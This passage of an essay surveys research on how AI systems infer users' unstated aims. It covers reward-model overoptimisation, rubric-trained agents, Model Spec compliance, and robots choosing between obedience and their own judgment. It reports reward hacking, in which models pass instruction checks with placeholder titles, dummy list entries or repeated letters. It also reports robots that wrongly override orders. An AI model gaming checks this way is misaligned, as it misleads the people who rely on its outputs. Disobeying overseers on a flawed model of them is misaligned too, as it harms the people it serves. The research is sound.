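This protection fails when an AI model produces the data, for example by labelling texts. A researcher can reword the prompt, rerun the model within minutes and publish a plan afterwards. The choice of model and prompt greatly affects the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that labels from the best models tested led to wrong statistical conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, even without intent to mislead.

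Thomas and colleagues suggest committing to a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the prompts on current models, registers them along with the rules for which future models are eligible, and uses the first eligible model released. In their sample of releases from four companies, the median wait would have been about ten days.

The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, the researchers looked for combinations that produced a false effect and checked whether it persisted with the next model.

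| | False effects found | Absent with the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The results for food diaries are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. After such a result, a second set of 100 tosses would fall short of 53 heads about 69% of the time, which is close to the 73% in the table. Many of the "hacks" may therefore have been chance results that would have disappeared in any independent repeat. Only two results on this task reached 59%, the threshold for significance in a standard statistical test.

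Readers still benefit when a chance result disappears, since p-hacking often consists of selecting chance results. The protocol also detected real effects about as well as repeating the measurement with the same model did. Waiting for a better model would not be enough without the commitment, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced a false effect with at least one combination.

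The study did not test AI analysts that choose their own specifications. If the researcher has fixed the data and the code, a newer model would run the same code and get the same answer, even if the researcher had picked that code from a hundred alternatives. The protocol could help if the researcher registered only the task, estimand and prompt, and then accepted whichever specification the next model chose. But a prompt that states a belief might influence the next model too, and a researcher who reruns the agent until it gives a welcome answer is again choosing a specification by its result.

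Preregistration can also make a wrong estimand harder to correct. If the drug company registers a plan to compare everyone assigned the drug with everyone assigned the placebo, it will get a valid estimate of 3 points for that comparison and have good reason not to change the plan afterwards. So someone who knows how the company will use the result needs to read the estimand before the company registers the plan. In this trial, asking "Should the answer include patients who stop taking the drug?" would be enough to find the mistake.

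## Training against judges who see only the question

An AI analyst could ask the drug company about patients who stop treatment, but its training may have given it little reason to. The person, model or program that scores its answers in training usually sees only the question and the answer. Training is also where researchers have measured answers improving and then getting worse.

### One training step

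Besides reward models and checking programs, developers can use another AI model as the judge. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that each kind of judge misses part of what developers want: a reward model reduces many people's judgments to one number, an AI judge adds its own blind spots, and a program leaves out whatever it can't check.

Suppose the shop manager's question about sales is one of the training questions. A simplified training step then has four parts:

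1. The developer takes the question from a large collection, which records what she typed but not why.
2. The system writes two answers. Answer A names the city-centre branch. Answer B does too, but adds that this branch has thirty staff and the suburban one eight.
3. A judge reads the question and both answers. It regards the line about staff as padding, so it gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.9.
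4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average, 0.95, and makes answers like A slightly more likely and answers like B slightly less likely.

The first part leaves out the aim, so the judge can only guess it. Suppose 70% of the people who type this question want to award a prize to the top branch and 30% want to hire staff.

| | Judge's score | Value for a prize | Value for hiring | Average value |
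|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |

The judge scored both answers correctly for the most common aim, but training on its scores favours the answer that helps people less on average. If the scores came from many raters who imagined the two aims in the right proportions, B would score higher. So judges who see only the question train a system to serve the aims they imagine. This doesn't necessarily make the system literal, and it is a problem mainly for people whose aims are less obvious.

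The standard notation also leaves out the aim. Wang and colleagues write both the score and the true objective as functions of a prompt x and an answer y. Unless the prompt states the aim, even the true objective assigns an answer the same value whether a manager wants to hire someone or award a prize.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of what happens when a system keeps optimising for an imperfect score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model, and treated its score as the true objective.

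The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised the answers of GPT-3 models for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers, as in the selection model. In reinforcement learning, repeated training steps change the model itself.

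#### How far the answers have moved

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. An OpenAI post on measuring Goodhart's law gives a simple case. If a system keeps only answers from a group that the original model would produce with probability p, the divergence is −log p. Keeping only the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

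Best-of-100 is slightly less selective than that. We can find its divergence by giving each answer a rank u, the share of answers with a lower proxy score. If there are no ties, a single randomly drawn answer is equally likely to have any rank, so its rank has density 1. The rank of the best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over winning answers, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100.

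#### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted a curve for each method. The gold score starts at zero, and α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Gold score at distance d | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/2β | α²/4β |
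| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | βe^(α/β − 1) |

As an illustration of best-of-n, take α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers written | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at about 150 answers and then falls. If a better proxy lowered β to 0.2, the peak would rise from 1.00 to 1.25 and move to about 1,400 answers.

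The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. This test makes the result more convincing than if they had fitted the curve after seeing all the data.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better among the ones a proxy learned from, the proxy learns to favour length and keeps doing so after more length stops helping. They had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The regressional variant can't explain the fall by itself, because with normally distributed errors it never makes answers worse.

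#### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Wang and colleagues propose that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, which this small comparison does not support. But the GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may fail for models that can.

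Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point did not improve the best gold score it could reach. In these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

Distance is not a fair basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for a similar gain. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically move the model about 10 nats before the true objective declined. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 answers to move that far, and a system that writes only a few drafts for a user stays well short of it.

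### The gold model's blind spot

The gold model's score also depends only on the prompt and the answer. Given the manager's question, it might give the literal answer the maximum score, and a perfect proxy would reproduce that mistake. The peak therefore shows where more optimisation stops raising the gold model's score, and answers may stop getting more useful to the manager at a different point.

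Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the labels. They did not measure the gap between the labels and what people intend, and they call this the main limitation of their work. OpenAI's post likewise sets aside the possibility that human preferences miss what matters.

OpenAI reports that its question-answering system WebGPT did significantly better in human comparisons when it wrote just four answers and kept the one with the highest score. Moderate optimisation can therefore produce answers that people prefer, though people who compare answers to someone else's question don't know the aim either.

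#### Later measurements

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-model setup to test combining several reward models as a remedy. Combining models trained on the same kind of labels would still not supply the information about the aim that those labels lack.

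Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one, based on a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, so further improvements soon require far more data.

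The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.992 and 0.990). The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The theory behind the formula suggests that the amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is roughly the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more nats. Maier, Maier and David argued that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, but this rule offers a rough guide to it. The rule concerns only agreement with the judge that supplied the comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a model against the proxy.

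### Rubrics for long reports

A single overall score is a crude target for a long report, so some developers use a rubric of separate criteria instead. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small research agent of the same name that was trained this way. An AI judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the report's score is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. A report that fully meets a criterion with weight 3, half meets one with weight 2 and misses one with weight 1 scores (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67.

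Fixed criteria can miss problems that appear during training, so DR Tulu's rubrics evolve. Before training, GPT-4.1 usually writes the first criteria from the question and some search results. During training, DR Tulu writes several reports on each question, and GPT-4.1 compares them and proposes new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse. The method keeps the new criteria on which the reports' scores vary most and drops any on which they all score the same. In a small test, some answers to a request for a survey paper contained Python code. GPT-4.1 added criteria against including code, and the problem became less common.

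Neither GPT-4.1 nor the judge is told the user's purpose. GPT-4.1 receives the question, the reports and the existing criteria when it writes new criteria, and the judge receives the question, one report and one criterion. The rule for dropping criteria could make this worse. If GPT-4.1 guessed that the shop manager was hiring and proposed a criterion about headcounts, but every report answered only the literal question, all the reports would score zero on that criterion and the method would drop it.

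#### Whether richer rubrics help

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric in short training runs. The table gives scores on four benchmarks, each with its own rubrics written or checked by people.

| Rubric used in training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
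| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written from the question alone | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written from the question and search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

With the general rubric, the model improved on ScholarQA and got worse on the other three benchmarks. When search results informed the rubric, the model kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the losses. This looks like Goodhart's law, with a better proxy reducing the effect. But the training questions in these runs came from a single scientific collection closely related to ScholarQA, so their narrow range could also explain why the other scores fell.

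The full training run is the best evidence against pessimism about judges who see only the question. It raised DR Tulu's average from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains on every benchmark. Evolving rubrics accounted for up to 2 points of the average. Training on AI-written criteria therefore helped the agent meet criteria that people had written or approved.

Even so, the runs with the highest training scores did not always do best on the benchmarks, although training and benchmark scores usually rose together within a run. The researchers suspect that a model can learn its training judge's preferences. They also note that, as in the shop manager's case, some benchmark criteria "may not be clear from the question alone".

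Training may also contribute to DR Tulu's trouble with incomplete questions. Wen and colleagues point out that developers typically train research agents on fully specified questions, so the agents get little practice with incomplete ones. But all three agents they tested had the same trouble, so DR Tulu's rubrics can't be the only cause.

### Answers that pass the check

A program that checks whether a response follows instructions is easier to satisfy without doing the work. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. The program looks only for the brackets, so a model can pass by returning the word "title" inside them.

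To measure this behaviour, the researchers wrote trap instructions designed to elicit such shortcuts. The *hack rate* is the share of traps in which the answer shows a known shortcut, such as copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries or repeating a letter to reach a word count. The researchers kept the traps out of the training score because a model trained on them could learn to avoid detection.

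When only programs checked the answers, a 7-billion-parameter model's hack rate peaked at 65.74%. A benchmark of checkable instructions would not have revealed the problem, since a model trained without the researchers' remedy scored 90.0% on one, IFEval, despite a high hack rate.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, IntentCheck, is a second judge that works out the intent from the instruction and checks whether the answer fulfils it. The answer earns a reward only if it passes both this check and the ordinary ones. They report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not solve the problem, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that such a penalty mostly acts like stopping training early.

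The model could follow instructions properly without gaming the checks. With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 72.64% to 83.73% on IFEval, and from 52.0% to 56.1% on FollowBench, which includes open-ended instructions. Its general abilities stayed about the same. The result doesn't depend on a powerful judge either, since a 7-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well for IntentCheck as a 32-billion-parameter one.

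However, the traps detect only shortcuts that the researchers thought of. Another limitation is that IntentCheck infers intent from the instruction itself. This is enough for the blog title, because the user clearly wants a real one. But IntentCheck would probably approve the literal answer about the city-centre branch, since the manager's question doesn't mention hiring.

### Giving the judge the aim

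DR Tulu's training suggests a way to score answers against a less obvious aim. Shao and colleagues deliberately give the rubric writer information that the agent lacks while writing, such as the other reports. That information could also include the user's aim. A developer could train the agent on incomplete questions and have the judge score its answers against the complete ones, a setup Wen and colleagues used to test agents.

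If the complete question concerned tonsil patients, a simple rubric would reward an agent for happening to guess tonsils. An agent can't tell from a question that fits several kinds of patient which kind is meant, so the score should also reward asking the user or stating which patients the report covers.

Users' later reactions are another source of feedback, because users know their own aims. If the manager replies, "I meant where we need more staff," a developer can mark the first answer down. Zhang, Knox and Choi apply this idea to clarifying questions. Ratings alone are less reliable, because users may not notice that an answer doesn't meet their needs, as in the Oxford trial.

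New ratings from people who see only the question would correct the proxy where the model had learned to exploit it. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained proxy in each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd with four rounds. But if the raters still didn't know that the manager was hiring, they would go on preferring the literal answer.

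## Inferring the aim from the question

A judge who sees only the question can't reward an answer for serving an aim that the question leaves out. But the question is still evidence about that aim, so a system can consider why someone would ask it in those words and choose the answer that works best across the likely reasons. Researchers developed this idea for robots, whose designers write down an objective, and for conversation, where listeners guess why someone is asking.

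### A written objective as evidence

A *reward function* is a rule for scoring a robot's behaviour, and the robot tries to get the highest score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes one for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards quick arrival and penalises driving on grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice hadn't considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

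Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. They assume that a designer has certain situations in mind and is likely to choose a function if it leads to behaviour she would value in those situations. *Inverse reward design* means reasoning backwards from the function Alice chose to what she values.

Let s be the stated reward and w a candidate for the true one. Let f(s) list the features of the robot's behaviour when it follows s in the situations the designer had in mind, such as the number of steps and the amount of grass crossed. Then w·f(s), which multiplies each feature by its true weight and adds up the results, is how much the designer would value that behaviour if w were the true reward. The assumption becomes

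P(s | w) ∝ exp(β w·f(s)),

where β describes how good the designer is at choosing. If β is zero, she chooses at random and the stated reward is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(w | s) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·f(s)) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the stated reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·f(s′)) over every reward s′ the designer could have stated. Dividing by Z(w) prevents the robot from favouring a candidate merely because all behaviour scores highly under it.

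The formula also applies to the shop manager. Suppose she can ask about total sales or sales per person. If she is picturing branches with eight staff each, both questions lead to the same branch, so each is worth 1 to her whichever figure she cares about, and her choice gives no evidence of which one that is. If she is picturing a chain that includes the thirty-person branch, the question that matches her concern is worth 1 and the other perhaps 0.2. With β = 3, someone who cares about total sales is then about 11 times as likely to ask about total sales as someone who cares about sales per person (e^(3 × 0.8) ≈ 11). The same question can therefore be strong evidence of her aim or none, depending on which branches she had in mind.

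*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the true reward need not be among those a designer could state. Similarly, what the manager wants may be too complicated to type as a question.

### How uncertainty leads to caution

Alice's training map contains no lava, so f(s) has a zero for lava whatever reward she states. A candidate reward that heavily penalises lava therefore fits her choice as well as one that gives it no weight. The robot learns how she trades distance against grass, but not how much she wants to avoid lava.

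Uncertainty about the terrain doesn't by itself make the robot careful. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and thinks a cell of unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100 points. It can take a four-step route that crosses one such cell or a ten-step route that avoids it.

| Route | Terrain worth −100 | Terrain worth 0 | Terrain worth +100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
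| Direct | −104 | −4 | 96 | −4 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidates takes the direct route, just as it would if the terrain were known to be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot sample candidate rewards and plan for the worst of them, so it takes the detour. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

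The method was tested in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In the simpler versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In the harder versions, it saw only 50 numbers for each cell and had no built-in lava detector.

Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, and they reliably avoided it in the simpler versions of the task. Every method did worst when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Some lava cells then looked like targets, and the robot no longer had the information that would have shown they were unusual.

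One version imitated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A literal robot could head for the lava if its reward relied on the wrong sensor. The inferring robot inferred that Alice's reward would have worked equally well with either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed. This defends against the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy fails outside the range where people relied on it. Total sales and sales per person likewise agree on ordinary branches. When they disagree about the city-centre branch, a cautious system would report the disagreement.

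No human designers took part in these experiments. In the simpler versions, the researchers picked the stated reward at random, and in the harder ones they wrote it themselves. The results therefore show that the method makes a robot act cautiously around things its designer never considered. The experiments didn't test whether real designers choose rewards the way the formula assumes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with people for later.

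### Questions as decision problems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to *pragmatics*, the study of how people interpret words in context. If someone says some of the apples are red, you usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said "all".

In *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, van Rooy (2003) similarly argues that people ask questions to help them decide what to do, so whether an answer is good depends on the decision. If a passenger stepping off a plane is asked where she is and says "Helsinki", she knows where she is. But if she gives the same answer as she steps out of a taxi in the city, the driver may conclude that she is lost.

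An incomplete answer can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose someone who wants an Italian newspaper is choosing whether to walk to the station or the palace, and both sell one. "At the station" is an incomplete answer to "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", but it settles where to walk. The manager has the opposite problem, since "The city-centre branch" answers her question completely but doesn't settle where to hire.

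Van Rooy describes a *decision problem* by the actions someone is considering, how good each action would be in each possible situation, and how likely each situation is. The best choice for now is the action with the highest expected utility. The value of learning a fact C is

UV(C) = (best expected utility after learning C) − (best expected utility now),

and the value of asking a question is the average of this over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If no answer would change what the person does, the question is worth nothing. Between two questions of equal value, van Rooy prefers the one that asks for less detail.

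A listener often has to work out what a question means. Van Rooy suggests assuming that people ask useful questions, and choosing the interpretation that would help the asker most. "Who will come to the concert?" then means "Which of the people I care about will come?", so the listener doesn't need to list the whole audience.

This assumption can mislead a system when people ask poor questions. Suppose that half of the managers asking about branches are planning a bonus for the best-selling branch and half are planning to hire. In the bonus group, 30% type "Which branch had the highest sales last quarter?", compared with 20% in the hiring group. The probability that someone who typed it is planning a bonus is then 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 0.6. A system that overestimates how well its users choose their questions might assume that only 2% of the hiring group would type this. It would then put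 the probability of a bonus at 0.15/(0.15 + 0.01), or 0.94, and give the literal answer. A system can therefore reason carefully about aims and still answer literally because it assumes that people ask for exactly what they need.

#### Answers beyond yes and no

People often give more information than a question asks for. If a hotel guest asks whether there is a gym, a receptionist might reply, "No, but you can use the one across the road." *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on replies to yes-or-no questions. The experiments provide evidence that people add information because it is relevant to the asker's goals, and that what they add depends on the situation.

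The researchers then gave the same items to language models. Most of the models did not adjust their answers as people did, and they tended to include irrelevant information, like a receptionist who answers the guest by listing every facility in the hotel. GPT-3 answered like a human only when the prompt contained an example and an explanation of the reasoning behind it. GPT-3 is now far out of date, so this result is a poor guide to current models, but it does show that a system can write a long answer without inferring the aim.

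### Whether to guess or ask

In the branch-sales example, there is a 0.6 probability that the manager is planning a bonus and a 0.4 probability that she is planning to add staff. The system can give the literal answer or a fuller one that also reports headcounts and sales per person. The values below are illustrative.

| | Bonus (0.6) | Staff (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
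| Fuller answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Ask, then give the better answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92, minus the cost of asking |

As in the training example, the fuller answer has the higher expected value even though it serves the likelier aim slightly less well.

Asking improves on the fuller answer by only 0.06, so the system should ask only if the delay and annoyance reduce the value to the manager by less than that. Van Rooy's formula gives the same result. Learning that she is planning a bonus raises the best expected value from 0.86 to 1, a gain of 0.14. Learning that she is hiring lowers it to 0.80, a change of −0.06, because the available answers serve that aim less well. The average is 0.6 × 0.14 − 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.06.

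If p is the probability of a bonus, the literal answer is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and the fuller answer is worth 0.8 + 0.1p. The literal answer is better only when p is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Asking is worth 0.8 + 0.2p, before any deduction for the question itself.

| Probability of a bonus | Literal answer | Fuller answer | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
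| 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Asking the user about their aim is most useful when the two answers the system could give are about equally good, which here happens when one aim is much more likely than the other. A system that asked whenever the two aims were about equally likely would often ask at the wrong time.

The fuller answer is also why asking gains so little. If the system's only alternative were the literal answer, asking would be worth 0.24 when p is 0.6. Many questions have no good answer that covers every aim, or have so many possible aims that covering them all would take eleven pages. The system has more reason to ask in those cases.

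The estimate of 0.06 depends on what the system does with the reply. If it misunderstands one reply in ten and gives the wrong one of its two answers, the expected value after asking falls to 0.89 and the gain is only 0.03. But a system that knows the manager is hiring could also check the queues and write an answer worth 1 instead of 0.8, which would raise the gain to 0.14. Asking is also more useful before long tasks, because a question takes the user about as long to answer before an hour of research as before a single look-up, but a wrong guess wastes the hour.

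The same calculation helps the system choose what to ask the user. "Is this for a bonus or for hiring?" is a useful question because the two aims call for different answers. The system gains nothing by asking how large the bonus will be, because it would name the same branch whatever the amount.

### When inference does worse than obedience

The discussion so far has assumed that the system starts with the correct set of possible aims, which is the hardest part to get right. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when this assumption fails in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. Both have the same interests, but only the person knows what they are, and the person sometimes gives a poor order. An obedient robot carries out every order, while an inferring robot uses the orders it has received to estimate what the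 person values and does whatever looks best by that estimate.

Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the expected value of the robot's action minus the expected value of following the order. If the robot has a correct model of the person, the best inferring robot never has a negative advantage, because it can always follow the order and does something else only when it expects a better result. It always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake. People who make more mistakes have more to gain in the end, but the robot learns more slowly from them because their orders are noisier evidence.

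This guarantee fails when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features could do worse than if they had simply obeyed, and they disobeyed more often than they should have. Robots whose models included irrelevant features still did better than if they had simply obeyed, and they obeyed more often than robots with the correct model. A developer who isn't sure which aims matter should therefore include too many in the model rather than too few.

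Suppose the manager asks for a hiring plan for a branch that is average in sales, headcount and queues. If those are the only features in the system's model, another branch will look like a better place to hire, however the system weighs them. The system will conclude that she has made a mistake and recommend somewhere else. But she chose the branch because its head retires in spring. The system's model of what she wants leaves that out, so the plan she asked for would have served her better.

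Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation. After each order, it estimates what the person values from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order based on that estimate. A robot that uses maximum likelihood estimation should nearly always agree with a single order, since it has no other evidence. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, robots that made this check did better than robots that inferred values without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

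These results come from simulations in which the person's mistakes follow a simple formula, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes don't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

I think their warning applies less strongly to answers than to actions. A robot has to either follow the order or do something else, but an answer can give what was asked for and add to it. The fuller answer still names the city-centre branch, so a manager who is planning a bonus gets what she asked for. It is worth at least 0.8 for either aim, whereas the literal answer can be worth as little as 0.2. The warning applies fully to an agent that would pay the bonus or post the job advert itself, because it can't cover both aims and a wrong guess may be hard to undo.

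#### Users who don't want the system to guess

Users may resent a system that second-guesses them, particularly when they have good reasons they chose not to explain. We can include this resentment in the calculation by lowering the value of the fuller answer for someone who wanted only the name of a branch. With a 0.6 probability of a bonus, that value would have to fall from 0.9 to 0.6 for the literal answer to be equally good. A line about headcounts is unlikely to annoy anyone that much, but a paragraph explaining that total sales is the wrong thing to ask about might.

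The experiments described earlier provide some indirect evidence. Leung and Urminsky's participants rated broader answers about as useful as ordinary ones, and in the study by Sayres and colleagues, people preferred a health chatbot that asked about their circumstances. But those systems added information or asked for it rather than replacing what the user had requested, which seems much more likely to cause resentment. The simplest precaution is to answer the stated question first and put the inferred part after it, where the user can ignore it.

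Another objection is that the inferred aim is itself a proxy. If a system wrote thousands of drafts and kept the one that best fitted its estimate of the manager's aim, it could exploit errors in that estimate just as it could exploit her wording. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly answer this, because their robot keeps a range of candidate rewards and avoids plans that do badly under any of them. This protects the user only if one of the candidates is close to the true aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Milli and colleagues found the same one.

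### OpenAI's written rules

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model should follow instructions while respecting their "explicit wording and underlying intent". The October 2025 edition lists misunderstanding a task among the main risks, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files on it. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

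This advice is close to the calculation above. Asking doesn't help if the same answer is best whatever the manager wants, but it may help a lot if the best answer depends on a guess. But OpenAI's phrase doesn't specify how much a question burdens the user or how sure the model should be before it goes ahead.

Other rules in the same edition also deal with intent. Context can implicitly override the document's lowest-ranking defaults, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. The model should also disregard an instruction that it suspects is a mistake. When it can't tell whether a message is a follow-up or a change of subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier conversation still matters. If the manager had mentioned her hiring budget two messages before asking about sales, the model would therefore lean towards an answer about staffing.

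The rules are stricter when the model acts on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in September 2025 compared an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only if the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the kinds of action, the intermediate goals and the costs. It should also prefer reversible actions. This is sensible because it gives a model more freedom to guess when answering than when acting. The agent must still infer implicit agreement, so the rule reduces guessing but doesn't eliminate it.

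OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for leading questions. OpenAI's explanatory post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, adds that the company expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects.

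In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi sees a longer-term danger in rules that rely on intent. Thezvi agrees that a model has to follow the spirit of its rules and pick up implicit requests for the system to work well, and thinks language models are good at this. But thezvi argues that the approach has "unfortunate implications" once systems are capable enough and reason hard enough about what their rules are for. The manager could ignore a mistaken recommendation, but the same reasoning would be more worrying in an agent with access to the payroll.

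#### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely six of them follow it. They used 596 prompts that test 225 specific points, each with a short rubric describing compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scored every response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

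| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is substantial, although Guo and Wolfe note that some of it was to be expected because the document has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also did the grading, so its two-point lead over the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking means little.

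These scores are for the whole document, which also covers dangerous requests, honesty and style. Guo and Wolfe don't score inferring intent or asking at the right time separately. Their prompts are short text conversations about everyday situations and don't cover agents, for whom a wrong guess can do the most damage. The benchmarks of incomplete questions are more direct evidence, and in them models seldom asked for clarification unless the prompt encouraged it.

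One of the published examples rewards a literal reading. A developer has told a chatbot to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three to choose from. Only a response with exactly one haiku complies with OpenAI's rules, which rank a developer's instructions above a user's. But a model can score well on such prompts by following the wording closely, so a high overall score doesn't show that it is good at working out what people want.

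Like the training judges, the grader has no access to aims the user hasn't stated. A better test would pair the same question with different unstated aims and score each response against all of them.
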